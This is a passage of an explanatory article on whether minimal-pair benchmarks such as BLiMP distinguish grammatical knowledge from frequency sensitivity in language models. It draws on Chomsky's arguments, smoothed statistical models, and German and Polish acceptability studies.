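# Can minimal-pair tests tell grammatical knowledge from sensitivity to frequency in language models?

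## What do grammaticality, acceptability and a minimal-pair score mean?

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text (a corpus) that can assign a probability to any sequence of words. A minimal-pair test uses these probabilities to study what the model has learned about grammar. The researcher gives the model two sentences that differ as little as possible, one grammatical and one not, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and counts the model right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The model's score is the share of pairs it gets right, out of thousands. Researchers commonly treat this score as a measure of the model's grammatical knowledge.

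That treatment is open to doubt, because grammar is only one of the things that affect a sentence's probability. Rare words or an odd message can also lower it. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1950s that neither frequency in a corpus nor statistical probability determines whether a sentence is grammatical, yet a minimal-pair test compares only probabilities. Part of the confusion over these tests arises because even specialists mix up "grammaticality" and "acceptability".

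### Grammaticality and acceptability

A sentence is grammatical if it conforms to the rules of a speaker's language. Speakers follow these rules but can't state most of them, so linguists have to infer them. Linguists can collect judgments of acceptability, which is how good a sentence sounds to speakers, usually as ratings on a scale. Leivada and Westergaard (2020), in *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences*, point out that "grammaticality judgment tasks" and "acceptability judgment tasks" use exactly the same technique. Both measure acceptability, because grammaticality cannot be observed directly.

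In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky assigned grammaticality to competence and acceptability to performance. Competence is a speaker's knowledge of the language. Performance is the use of that knowledge in speaking, understanding and judging, which is also affected by memory limits, distraction and mistakes. Chomsky held that grammaticality and acceptability both come in degrees, but that the two scales do not coincide, because grammaticality is only one of many factors that affect acceptability.

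Chomsky's own example of a grammatical sentence that sounds bad is, slightly shortened, "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out is my friend". Most readers get lost in it, yet it combines three simple statements: the students recognized the boy, the boy pointed out the man, and the man is my friend. The sentence sounds fine with one relative clause ("the man who the boy pointed out is my friend"), and applying the same rule again adds the second. Linguists call the result doubly centre-embedded. Chomsky attributed the difficulty to finite memory, since the reader has to remember both "the man" and "the boy" until their verbs appear. Putting a clause inside another of the same type seems to make a sentence even harder to follow, so he suggested, more tentatively, that the mind has difficulty starting an analytic procedure while it is still carrying out the same one.

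The comparative illusion "More people have been to Russia than I have" is the opposite case, a sentence that sounds fine but is not. *The Anatomy of a Comparative Illusion* (Wellwood, Pancheva and colleagues, 2018) explains the fault by comparing it with "More people have been to Russia than elephants have", which is silly but well-formed because it compares a number of people with a number of elephants. The "than" clause needs something to count, which in English means a bare plural such as "elephants". "I" cannot fill that role, just as it cannot in "How many I have been to Russia?", so the illusion would have to mean that the number of people who have been to Russia exceeds the number of me.

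How good it sounds depends on the wording. In an experiment by Wellwood and colleagues with 64 people, sentences of this type with third-person subjects ("than the boy did") averaged 3.33 on a seven-point scale, against 5.82 for well-formed controls. People gave these sentences high ratings nearly as often as low ones, perhaps depending on whether they noticed the problem. In *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference*, Zhang, Wang and Shain (2025) analysed ratings from 494 people and found the illusion strongest with the classic wording, "than I have". Its ratings came close to those for the acceptable control "Many students have been to Russia more than I have".

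Zhang and colleagues describe the fault in the comparative illusion as one of meaning, while Wellwood and colleagues describe it as one of both syntax and meaning. Another of Leivada and Westergaard's examples, "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", is more clearly ungrammatical because it has three subjects and only two verbs, yet people tend to accept it. The overload that makes Chomsky's grammatical sentence sound bad also keeps readers from noticing the missing verb in this one.

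Grammaticality and acceptability also diverge in less striking examples. Juzek (2025), in *The Syntactic Acceptability Dataset (Preview)*, took 1,000 sentences from syntax textbooks and the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*, kept their original labels of grammatical or ungrammatical, and collected an average of more than 30 ratings per sentence from lay speakers of American English. When the rating scale was split at its midpoint, labels and ratings agreed for 83.3% of the sentences (89.3% of the grammatical ones but only 69.6% of the ungrammatical ones). "John perfectly rolled the ball", ungrammatical according to its source, averaged 6.22 out of 7. Either the raters overlooked a violation or the linguist had the rule wrong, and we cannot tell which from the rating alone.

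### Frequency of what?

Frequency is how often something occurs in a corpus, whether a word, a combination of words or a construction. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) measures word frequency on the Zipf scale, a logarithmic scale on which one point means a tenfold difference and a value of 3 means roughly one occurrence per million words. A combination can be rare even when its words are common, as in "these book". A construction is a pattern with open slots, and it has its own frequency, whatever words fill it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their control sentences with "many … more than" lost some points because that pattern is uncommon. Chomsky's centre-embedded sentence is a very rare construction made entirely of common words.

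### How a model arrives at a sentence's probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sentence, its string probability, then follows from the chain rule of probability theory:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

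where the bar means "given". The products get very small, so researchers take logarithms and add them up. The negative of a log probability is called surprisal, and high surprisal means low probability.

A language model gives every string a probability greater than zero. The network produces a number, positive or negative, for each token in the vocabulary. It raises the constant e to the power of each number and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Since e to any power is greater than zero, every token has a probability above zero, and so does every string, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, observe that on some linguistic theories an ideal grammar would give ungrammatical strings a probability of zero. They also argue that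 this would be undesirable in a language model, which has to cope with the ungrammatical things people write.

There is no natural probability cut-off below which a string counts as ungrammatical. Length also affects the score, because each further token multiplies the string's probability by a number below one, so a long grammatical sentence can easily be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. Comparing two closely matched sentences avoids at least the problem of length.

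### BLiMP, the standard design

*BLiMP* (the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs), by Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, turned the comparison into a large standard test for English. It has 67 paradigms, grouped into 12 broader phenomena, and each paradigm is a set of 1,000 pairs that test the same contrast. Some paradigms test agreement ("Many girls insulted themselves" versus "Many girls insulted herself"). Others test which verbs take an object ("Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" versus "Rose wasn't boasting Mark") or where a question word may be moved from ("Which bikes is John fixing?" versus "Which is John fixing bikes?").

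A script generated the 67,000 pairs from templates that linguists wrote, one for each paradigm. It filled the slots from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items, which the team had annotated with the features needed to preserve the intended contrast. The script sometimes produces implausible sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers". Warstadt and colleagues accept this because, they argue, both sentences in the pair are then equally implausible, so a difference in probability should still come from the grammar.

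To check the labels, 20 people each judged five pairs from every paradigm, choosing the better sentence, as the models do. The majority choice matched the label in 96.4% of cases, and individual choices matched it in 88.6%. The team left out two further paradigms that failed the check. The labels are claims about grammar that linguists built into the templates, while the check measures acceptability. The high agreement shows that BLiMP contains few cases like the comparative illusion, where grammaticality and acceptability differ.

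A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher log probability, and its accuracy is the proportion of pairs it gets right. The difference between the two log probabilities is the margin. Accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin, so a correct pair with a small margin counts as much as one with a large margin.

White and Arase give the pair "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". The table shows scores for this pair, calculated from invented but plausible probabilities. The logarithms are natural, and each word counts as one token, as does the full stop.

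| Token | Probability in "this" version | Probability in "these" version | Contribution to margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| finds | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0 |
| this / these | 0.02 | 0.005 | 1.4 |
| book | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 4.6 |
| full stop | 0.1 | 0.002 | 3.9 |
| Whole sentence | 4 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9.9 |

The log probabilities are about −26.2 and −36.1, so the model correctly prefers the grammatical sentence, by a margin of 9.9. But only part of that margin reflects agreement. "Victoria finds these" is a grammatical beginning, so the 1.4 at the third token reflects only that "this" is, on these numbers, the more common continuation. The agreement violation shows up at "book", and again at the full stop, because until then the sentence could have continued as "these book reviews". In a pair where "these" is correct ("Victoria finds these books" against "Victoria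 finds this books"), the 1.4 would count against the grammatical sentence. That hardly matters with a familiar noun. With a noun that was very rare in the training data, the agreement part of the margin could shrink below 1.4, and the model would then prefer the ungrammatical sentence because "this" is more common.

Some researchers therefore compare only the probability of the critical word, either two different words after the same beginning or the same word after two different beginnings. Warstadt and colleagues tried both methods on the parts of BLiMP that allow them. Averaged over many paradigms, the results were similar to those from comparing whole sentences, though results for some individual paradigms differed.

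### Two readings of a high score

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, got 83.0% of BLiMP's pairs right, where guessing would get 50%. On one reading, a score like this shows that the model has a generalisation over categories. It treats nouns, as well as "this" and "these", as singular or plural, and gives more probability to combinations that match. Such a generalisation should extend to unfamiliar words, so the model should give "this wug" more probability than "these wug" even if "wug" never appeared in its training text. On the rival reading, the model tracks how often words and patterns occur. "This book" appears often in its training text and "these book" almost never, so no category of number is needed to explain its choice.

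The two readings predict the same answer for "book", so adding more pairs with common words cannot distinguish between them. Their predictions start to differ on pairs like White and Arase's "The jockeys antagonize this reformist" and "The jockeys antagonize these reformist", where the word combinations are too rare for the model to have seen them often. Even then, on the categorical reading, the model can apply its generalisation only if it has learned that "reformist" is a singular noun.

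Warstadt and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-2 could match people on subject–verb agreement without a concept of number that isn't tied to particular words, but they did not think BLiMP could rule this out. They suggested tests with made-up words. A model that used only counts of sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%, so it is hard to argue that such counts alone explain GPT-2's performance across the whole benchmark.

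Scores on individual paradigms can still be misleading. GPT-2 scored 97% on pairs that compare sentences like "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad" with the same sentence using "who" instead of "that". "Who" is wrong there because the clause has no gap for it to fill. On pairs where the clause does have a gap, so that "who" is right and "that" is wrong, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like", GPT-2 scored 55% and people scored 77%. A model with a general rule about "who" and gaps should do well on both types of pair. A tendency to give "that" more probability than "who" after such verbs would raise the score on the first type and lower it on the second, which is roughly the pattern in the results.

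The two readings are also closer than they look. If the patterns a model tracks can be as abstract as "plural determiner, then plural noun", tracking them requires categories too. Researchers still dispute how far the model's preference extends beyond the words and combinations that are common in its training data.

### Where frequency can enter

When frequency affects a score, the effect can come from the training evidence, the generalisation the model has learned from it, or the score itself.

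A model whose training data contains a construction five times has less evidence to learn from than one whose data contains it five thousand times. If the first model fails on that construction, it may have had too little evidence, and it could still be quite good at learning rules when evidence is plentiful.

What the model has learned may also be uneven. It might handle number reliably for "book" and "dog" but poorly for "reformist", even though the same English rules apply to all three. The rival readings differ on this unevenness, and a drop in accuracy with rare words is evidence of it only if the test separates it from the other two sources of frequency effects.

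Even a model with a flawless agreement rule would give a low probability to any sentence containing "reformist", because the word is rare. White and Arase stress that this alone shows no loss of grammatical sensitivity, since the rare word may lower the probability of both sentences in a pair and still leave the grammatical one more probable. But the effects of frequency don't always cancel out. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge". People write about a single moon far more often than about several, and in this pair that difference in frequency outweighs the agreement error.

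## What did Chomsky argue about frequency, meaning and probability?

GPT-2's preference for "The moon emerge" fits an argument of Chomsky's that dates back to *The Logical Structure of Linguistic Theory*, a 1955 manuscript published as a book only in 1975. *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956) gives a compressed version. People usually quote the version in chapter 2 of *Syntactic Structures* (1957).

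In that chapter, a language is a set of sentences, and a grammar is a device that generates all the grammatical strings of words and none of the ungrammatical ones. To test a proposed grammar, a linguist needs only clear cases, which any speaker would accept or reject without hesitation. The linguist can then use the grammar to decide the doubtful ones. Before building such a grammar, Chomsky considered three quick ways to tell grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. One could look for the string in a corpus, ask whether it means anything, or ask how probable it is. He rejected each for a different reason.

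### Why a corpus is not enough

A corpus is finite, and its contents depend partly on what people happened to say while someone was recording. Speakers can produce and understand an indefinite number of new sentences, so a grammar has to project the finite sample onto a much larger set of grammatical sentences, presumably an infinite one. Chomsky's example from 1956 was "John ate a sandwich" and "Sandwich a ate John". Even a large corpus might contain neither, but a grammar based on it should still include the first and exclude the second.

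Hardly anyone disputes this. Corpora also contain ungrammatical strings. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, point out that language models' training text inevitably includes people's slips, some kinds of which are frequent. But all this counts only against treating a list of attested sentences as a grammar. A language model isn't such a list, because it also gives a probability to strings that were never in its training text.

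### Why meaning is not enough

For the other two claims Chomsky used the most famous pair of strings in linguistics:

(1) Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.

(2) Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both are nonsense, yet any speaker of English recognises that only the first is grammatical. So having a meaning cannot be what makes a string grammatical.

The two sentences may not be equally meaningless. The first describes something absurd, ideas of a certain kind sleeping in a certain way, and people have written poems and stories to give it a sense. It is hard to say what the second describes. But a reader can understand the first sentence this way only by working out that "ideas" is the subject and "sleep" the verb, so the difference in meaning seems to depend on the grammar and cannot be used to define it.

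Chomsky also had examples that avoid this problem. "The child seems sleeping" is ungrammatical, though everybody understands it, while "the book seems interesting" is grammatical. Likewise, "read you a book on modern music?" is ungrammatical and "have you a book on modern music?" is grammatical (if old-fashioned now), though there is no semantic reason to prefer it. These pairs are better evidence than the colourless green ideas sentence because the ungrammatical strings make sense. BLiMP depends on the same separation of grammar from meaning when it counts "Sam ran around some glaciers" as a good sentence.

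### Why probability was supposed not to be enough

The third proposal was to base a theory of grammar on the statistical models commonly used in information theory to imitate English. Chomsky described the method in 1956. To build a second-order approximation to English, one counts how often each word follows each other word in a sample of text. A machine then produces text one word at a time, choosing each word with the probability it had in the sample after the preceding word. A third-order approximation uses the preceding two words, and so on. Some people suggested basing a grammar on such models because the output looks more like English as the order rises. The resemblance grows because longer stretches of the output are likely to come straight from the sample.

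Chomsky's argument against this has roughly the following steps.

1. Neither string (1) nor string (2), nor any part of either, has ever occurred in English discourse. ("Part" has to mean two or more words together, since the single words are all ordinary.)
2. A statistical model can judge a string only by how often it or its parts have occurred.
3. So any statistical model will treat the two strings alike, as equally remote from English.
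4. Speakers do not treat them alike.
5. So the ability to recognise grammatical sentences does not rest on statistical approximation.

The evidence for step 4 is behavioural. Speakers read (1) aloud with normal sentence intonation, but read (2) with a falling intonation on each word, as if reading a list of unrelated words. They also find (1) much easier to recall and quicker to learn. Chomsky offered these observations without citing experiments, though few readers will doubt them after trying the two strings aloud. He made the same point with the incomplete sentence "I saw a fragile ___". A speaker may never have met "whale" or "of" after "fragile", but will still know at once that only "whale" gives a grammatical sentence.

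Chomsky argued that it is circular to defend statistics by saying that (1) could be uttered in some far-fetched context and (2) never could, because a theory of grammar has to explain the basis for that claim.

The linguist Charles Hockett had described the sharp line between grammatical and ungrammatical strings as a kind of rounding, in which very low probabilities become "impossible" and all higher ones "possible". On that view, a grammar would be a simplified summary of the full statistics. Chomsky's premises rule this out, because rounding could never put two equally improbable strings on opposite sides of the line. His argument also works if grammaticality comes in degrees. A footnote in the 1957 chapter allows for levels of grammaticalness, and according to Lightfoot the 1955 manuscript made no two-way distinction at all. String (1) may well be less grammatical than "the book seems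 interesting", but it is still more grammatical than (2), even though (1) and (2) were supposed to be equally improbable.

### Do statistical models treat the two strings alike?

Step 3 is true of the models Chomsky described in 1956. A first-order approximation uses only the frequencies of single words, and since (1) and (2) contain the same five words, multiplying those frequencies gives the same product for both. A second-order approximation uses the probability of "green" after "colorless", of "ideas" after "green", and so on. If those combinations never occurred in the sample, their measured frequencies are zero, and so is the product for (1). The same is true of (2) and of every higher order, so no model of this kind can distinguish (1) from (2).

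By 1957 Chomsky had extended the claim from "order of approximation" models to "any statistical model", and in that form it is false. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, pointed out that it tacitly assumes a statistical model must give zero probability to anything absent from its sample. That happens only if the model's probabilities are the relative frequencies in the sample, and such a model fits the sample too closely to predict new text well. Pereira compared it to drawing a wiggly curve through every point on a graph, when a smoother curve that misses some of the points would predict the next one better. Statisticians already had methods, known as smoothing, for reserving some probability for unseen events, including one that I. J. Good published in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

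Pereira then tried a simple model on Chomsky's pair. It looks back only one word, but it passes through a small number of hidden classes:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) × P(c | x)

Here x is the current word, y is the next word, c is a class, and the sum runs over the model's 16 classes. The training text didn't mark which words were nouns or adjectives. A standard fitting procedure adjusted the classes to predict a body of newspaper text as well as possible.

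An invented example shows how this gives sensible probabilities to unseen pairs. Suppose that "green" belongs 80% of the time to a class that nouns tend to follow, and that "ideas" follows this class once in 2,000 cases. This class alone gives "ideas" a probability of 0.8 × 0.0005 = 0.0004 after "green", even if the pair never appears in the training text. In the reversed string, "green" comes after "ideas". If "ideas" belongs almost entirely to a class that verbs and prepositions tend to follow, and "green" follows that class once in 100,000 cases, the probability is about 0.00001, which is 40 times lower.

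The class model has too few parameters to memorise each word pair separately. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of all possible pairs has 100 million entries, while the class model needs about 320,000 parameters.

Pereira found that this model gave (1) about 200,000 times the probability of (2). Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, who are otherwise sceptical of string probability as a theory of grammar, also concede that Chomsky's argument fails for this pair. Their estimate used trigrams, or sequences of three words, and put the reversal about 38 times lower than the original. (They went on to test all 120 orders of the five words.)

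Chomsky's sentence is so famous that a model trained on web pages has probably seen it many times. A new pair is a fairer test, and Futrell (2026) gives one in *What can language models tell us about language?* GPT-2 assigned "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" a probability of about 2⁻⁹⁰ and the same words in reverse order about 2⁻⁹³, making the grammatical string roughly eight times more probable.

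All three models prefer the grammatical order, but their ratios vary widely, at 200,000, 38 and 8. GPT-2 is by far the best model of English among them but has the smallest ratio, although it was tested on a different pair. Pereira's model has the largest ratio, with only 16 classes and a memory of one word. The size of the ratio evidently depends on the model and the words, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much grammar a model has learned.

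### What the counterexamples leave standing

One counterexample refutes a claim about "any statistical model", but it does not show that statistical models can separate grammatical from ungrammatical strings in general. Chomsky had also partly foreseen the use of word classes. In a footnote, he rejects attempts to explain the contrast between (1) and (2) by the statistics of word-class sequences, and gives two reasons.

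One reason is that a string can look fine through any window of fixed size and still be ungrammatical as a whole. The footnote's example has the form "the man who ... are here", where a phrase of any length can fill the gap. In "the man who won the prizes are here", the opening words could begin a grammatical sentence and the closing words could end one. Pereira's model uses only neighbouring words, so it can't connect "are" with "man", and "prizes are" looks normal. The other reason is that a new sequence of word classes can be grammatical. Someone could put more adjectives before "house" in "I saw a ___ house" than anyone has ever used, and the sentence would still be grammatical. Pereira's model would give it some probability, but less with each added adjective.

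The first objection is weaker against a modern language model, which computes each word's probability from the whole sentence so far. Such a model could in principle connect "are" with "man" across a long gap. Whether it learns to do so is an empirical question that Chomsky's argument can't settle.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, thinks that the counterexamples miss Chomsky's broader point. Drawing on a later paper in which Chomsky criticised the philosopher W. V. Quine, Hao takes Chomsky's claim to be that a probability model can describe grammatical contrasts only if it includes a theory of induction, meaning some account of how a learner gets from the sentences it has met to those it hasn't. Every language model includes something of the kind (in Pereira's model it is the restriction to 16 classes), so Hao concludes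 that Chomsky and the critics agree.

That reading is generous to the 1957 text, which says "any statistical model". But it fits the footnote, where Chomsky declined to call a more elaborate relation between statistics and syntax "unthinkable" and objected only that every existing proposal had obvious flaws. The colourless-green result also does little to decide between grammar and frequency, because Pereira's model succeeds by counting classes of words as well as individual words, and those classes are already a small piece of grammar.

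### Grammatical and ungrammatical strings in one ranking

Chomsky also predicted that if all strings of a given length were ranked by how closely they approximate English, grammatical and ungrammatical strings would appear throughout the list, "from top to bottom", so no cut-off could separate them. Raising the order of approximation would not help, because a higher-order model excludes more and more grammatical sentences as too improbable while still allowing vast numbers of ungrammatical strings. His prediction about the ranking does not depend on unseen strings having zero probability.

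Smoothing and neural networks haven't changed this. Futrell gives two four-word strings, the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" and the ungrammatical "Snails died the old". GPT-2 gives the first a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁵ and the second about 2⁻⁴⁹, so the ungrammatical string is about 64 times more probable. It is also about two trillion times more probable than the grammatical "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily", a far bigger gap than one extra word would explain. By comparison, the factor of eight between that sentence and its reversal is tiny. Both rank very low and close together, so Chomsky's original argument would have held up much better if the chapter had said "nearly alike" instead of "identical".

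Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox use a different pair in their 2025 essay *The Science of Language in the Era of Generative AI*, which Wang and colleagues repeat. The first sentence is short:

(3) The key to the cabinets are on the table.

The other sentence in the pair, (4), starts with the same five words and adds thirteen more about how the key was too rusty to fit into the keyhole.

Sentence (3) is ungrammatical because "are" should agree with "key". People often make this mistake when a plural noun, such as "cabinets", comes just before the verb. Sentence (4) is grammatical, but the thought it expresses is so specific and unusual that hardly anyone will ever have reason to say it. Wang and colleagues therefore think people are almost certainly more likely to use (3) than (4).

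They also report from the essay that GPT-2's probabilities for the two sentences differ by a factor of 146 trillion. The factor is printed as favouring the grammatical (4), almost certainly by mistake. Wang and colleagues cite it to show that language models do not always give ungrammatical sentences the lower probability, which makes sense only if it favours (3). Sentence (4) also has nine more words than (3), and every extra word lowers the probability. If those nine words had an average probability of about one in 37, they would account for the whole factor.

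So length alone could produce most or all of this gap. Chomsky's claim was about strings of equal length, and Futrell's snail example illustrates it better. The example of the key and the cabinets shows instead that an ungrammatical string can be common because people often make a particular mistake. A model that predicts text well should give that mistake a fairly high probability.

### Is probability still evidence?

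Chomsky concluded that statistical studies have "no direct relevance" to characterising the set of grammatical utterances. This conclusion mixes two claims. The first is that probability is not grammaticality, so ranking strings by probability does not identify the grammatical ones. The examples above support this claim, and the linguist Roni Katzir has since used it to argue against large language models. The second is that probability provides no evidence about grammaticality, which does not follow from the first.

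Chomsky himself used intonation and recall as evidence of grammaticality, though neither is the same thing as grammaticality. People also recall short sentences better than long ones, and familiar words better than rare ones, so a ranking of all strings by ease of recall would surely mix grammatical and ungrammatical strings too. Recall still counts as evidence about (1) and (2), because they have the same words and the same length and differ in how the words are arranged. Futrell treats a model's probabilities in the same way, as a measurement that grammatical rules influence along with plausibility and the limits on people's performance, much as they influence reaction times and acceptability ratings.

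Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on a Dutch counterpart of BLiMP, using log probabilities averaged over sentence length. When they compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences regardless of pairing, the grammatical one scored higher 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they compared only the two members of each minimal pair, the figure rose to 84%. On a Russian collection of unpaired sentences, the same model scored 46%. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences therefore do mix in the probability ranking, as Chomsky predicted, and in the Russian data probability has no useful relation to the labels. But the Dutch sentences were the same in both comparisons, so matching them revealed much information that the overall ranking had hidden. Hu and colleagues have since given a formal account of why unpaired strings overlap in this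 way.

Futrell reports that GPT-2 gives the grammatical sentence "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty". Matching helps isolate the effect of agreement here too, since the sentences have the same length and nearly the same meaning. But the ratio is not a pure measure of agreement, because "key" and "keys" differ in frequency, just as "this" and "these" do.

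## How far does frequency shape what people find acceptable?

Frequency affects people's judgements as well as models' probabilities. Sentences tend to sound better when their words and patterns are common, but the link is loose, and its strength depends on which frequency is measured. The overall frequency of a construction is a poor predictor of how acceptable people find it, and how often a particular word appears in that construction is a better predictor.

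### Constructions that people accept but rarely use

German has two word orders for "because nobody tries to repair the bike", which are, word for word, "because nobody the bike to repair tries" and "because nobody tries the bike to repair". Kempen and Harbusch (2008), in *Comparing Linguistic Judgments and Corpus Frequencies as Windows on Grammatical Competence*, found that the German verbs for "try" and "promise" take the second order about 85% of the time. Yet two linguists had earlier collected judgements of such clauses, one of them informally, and neither found a preference for one order. Kempen and Harbusch attribute the imbalance in use to the effort of speaking, because a speaker who says "tries" early doesn't have to remember it while putting together the rest of the clause.

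Bader and Häussler (2011), in *From graded ratings to binary decisions*, compared the active, the regular passive and a passive formed with *bekommen* ("get"), roughly "the man got the book sent", across 120 German verbs like "send" and "bequeath". In 1.7 billion words of web text, the average verb appeared 16,549 times in the active, 4,530 times in the regular passive and only 91 times in the *bekommen* passive. When 36 people made quick yes-or-no judgements of sentences that mentioned giver, receiver and gift, they accepted 88% of the actives, 92% of the regular passives and 81% of the *bekommen* passives. The *bekommen* passive was therefore about 50 times rarer than the regular passive, but its acceptance rate was only 11 percentage points lower. People also accepted the regular passive slightly more often than the active, even though the active was much more common.

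In an earlier article, *Toward a model of grammaticality judgments* (2009), the same two linguists found that quick yes-or-no answers correlate highly with ratings on an open-ended scale, which suggests that they are not too crude for such a comparison.

Bader and Häussler also checked whether a verb sounds better in a construction where it appears more often than its overall frequency predicts. In the *bekommen* passive, the verb for "send" was expected about 84 times but appeared 235 times, while the verb for "steal" was expected 22 times and appeared 4 times. Verbs with a higher ratio of actual to expected uses in this construction got better judgements there (rank correlations of 0.31 and 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings). In the active and the regular passive, the correlations were close to zero. Almost all of these verbs are acceptable in those two common constructions, so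 how often a verb appears there mostly reflects how common it is overall.

Across the study, many combinations were acceptable but rare, and few were frequent but unacceptable. Earlier research summarised by Verhoeven and Temme (2017) found an exponential relation between acceptability ratings and frequency in speech, so a small drop in acceptability can go with a very large drop in use.

### Differences among sentences that hardly anyone uses

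If acceptability simply reflected frequency, all constructions that people never use should sound equally bad. Kempen and Harbusch tested this with German clauses like "that the producer proposes the actor to the director", where the subject and the two objects can come in six orders. The linguist Frank Keller had collected ratings for 24 patterns: the six orders with full noun phrases, and the same six with a pronoun replacing the subject, the direct object or the indirect object. Kempen and Harbusch searched for all 24 in two written corpora and one spoken one.

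Sixteen of the 24 patterns never occurred. The eight that did were the two highest-rated in each group of six, so ratings and frequency agree to that extent. But ratings varied widely among the sixteen that never occurred. Keller's participants scored each sentence in proportion to a reference sentence, and they gave the best of these sixteen about twice the score of the worst.

The corpora contained only 166 relevant clauses, however, and just 59 had full noun phrases throughout. An order that speakers use 2% of the time would be absent from a sample of 59 about 30% of the time. Kempen and Harbusch reply that three separate corpora gave similar results, which makes it likely that the missing orders are at least very rare. The better-sounding missing orders may still be slightly more common than the others, and a bigger corpus might show this.

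Kempen and Harbusch asked how a speaker could learn that a word order is "not too bad" without ever hearing it. They suggest that speakers have no rule for such orders and instead judge a sentence by how far it is from the way they would have said it themselves. German speakers usually put subjects and pronouns early, so Kempen and Harbusch scored each pattern by how early it placed them. The scores ranked the 24 patterns in the same order as the ratings, with one exception. Kempen and Harbusch chose this measure after Keller had shown that these two preferences explain much of the variation in the ratings, which makes the close match less impressive.

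### Errors that people often make

In the opposite mismatch, people often make an error but reject it when they notice it. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is one example. Leivada and Westergaard give others from real use, including a sentence about "the predictions that you during the months that you have been in office", which lacks a verb after the first "you". They also quote a 1987 statement by Ronald Reagan that opens with "since I was not informed" and has no main clause. Most people who read these sentences slowly will notice the errors, though they might well say something similar themselves.

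Errors like "the key to the cabinets are" are compatible with Bader and Häussler's finding that frequent but unacceptable combinations are rare. An error can be more common than many acceptable sentences but still less common than its correct version, and people presumably say "the key to the cabinets is" more often.

It isn't always clear what counts as an error, either. *Analyzing free variation with harmony* discusses German clauses that end in three verbs, as in "that Peter a letter has write want" ("that Peter wanted to write a letter"). Prescriptive grammars of Standard German allow only one of the six possible orders of the verbs. That order is the most frequent and the most acceptable, but the other five also differ from each other in frequency and acceptability. If some speakers use one of them regularly, it may well be grammatical in their variety of German.

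### How often a word appears in a construction

Suppose that two verbs each appear with a "that" clause 1,000 times in a corpus. One of them occurs 100,000 times in total and the other 5,000 times. The combinations are equally frequent, but the first verb takes a "that" clause 1% of the time and the second 20% of the time. This share is a conditional probability:

P(construction | verb) = occurrences of the verb in the construction / all occurrences of the verb

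Divjak (2017), in *The role of lexical frequency in the acceptability of syntactic variants*, tested which measures of frequency predict acceptability in Polish. Polish verbs that take an infinitive, as in "he decided to leave", differ in whether they also allow a "that" clause. The verb for "decide" allows one but the verb for "want" doesn't, and a verb's meaning does little to help learners predict this. Divjak had 285 students rate "that" clauses with 95 such verbs, and searched for the same combinations in a corpus of 1.5 billion words. The corpus had no examples for 26 of the verbs, and fewer than one per million words for another 51.

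Among the 69 verbs that did occur with a "that" clause, a verb's overall frequency had no detectable effect on the ratings. The conditional probability did have an effect, and once Divjak accounted for it, the raw frequency of the combination added nothing. The effect of conditional probability was clearest for verbs of medium frequency. It was not significant for the rarest quarter of the verbs, perhaps because speakers had met them too rarely to know which constructions they take. Verbs also got better ratings if they were recognisably related to other words. Divjak suggests that speakers may infer an unfamiliar verb's possible constructions from better-known related words.

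Among the 26 unattested verbs, people gave slightly higher ratings to the rarer ones. This may be because they treat absence as evidence. Someone who has heard a verb thousands of times, but never with a "that" clause, has more reason to think it doesn't take one than someone who has heard the verb only twice. Psychologists call this entrenchment, and Sassenhagen, in *Frequency Sensitivity of Neural Responses to English Verb Argument Structure Violations*, notes that English ratings collected by Ben Ambridge and colleagues in 2008 are compatible with it. In the Polish data, though, much of the effect came from a few very common verbs, such as those for "can" and "must", which never take a "that" clause.

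These frequency effects were modest. In Divjak's study, the strongest predictor of a person's rating for a sentence was how highly that person rated unrelated sentences.

For one contrast in English, frequency might replace the grammatical explanation altogether. "What did John say that Mary bought?" sounds fine, but "What did John whisper that Mary bought?" sounds odd to many people. Some linguists think the clause after "whisper" is an island, a clause with hidden structure that a question word cannot move out of. In *A Verb-frame Frequency Account of Constraints on Long-Distance Dependencies in English*, Liu, Ryskin and colleagues (2022) proposed instead that the question sounds odd because "whisper that" is rare.

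The two explanations make different predictions about statements. If hidden structure blocks the question word, the question should be less acceptable, but the statement "John whispered that Mary bought something" should be unaffected. If the problem is that "whisper that" is rare, the statement should be less acceptable too, by about as much as the question.

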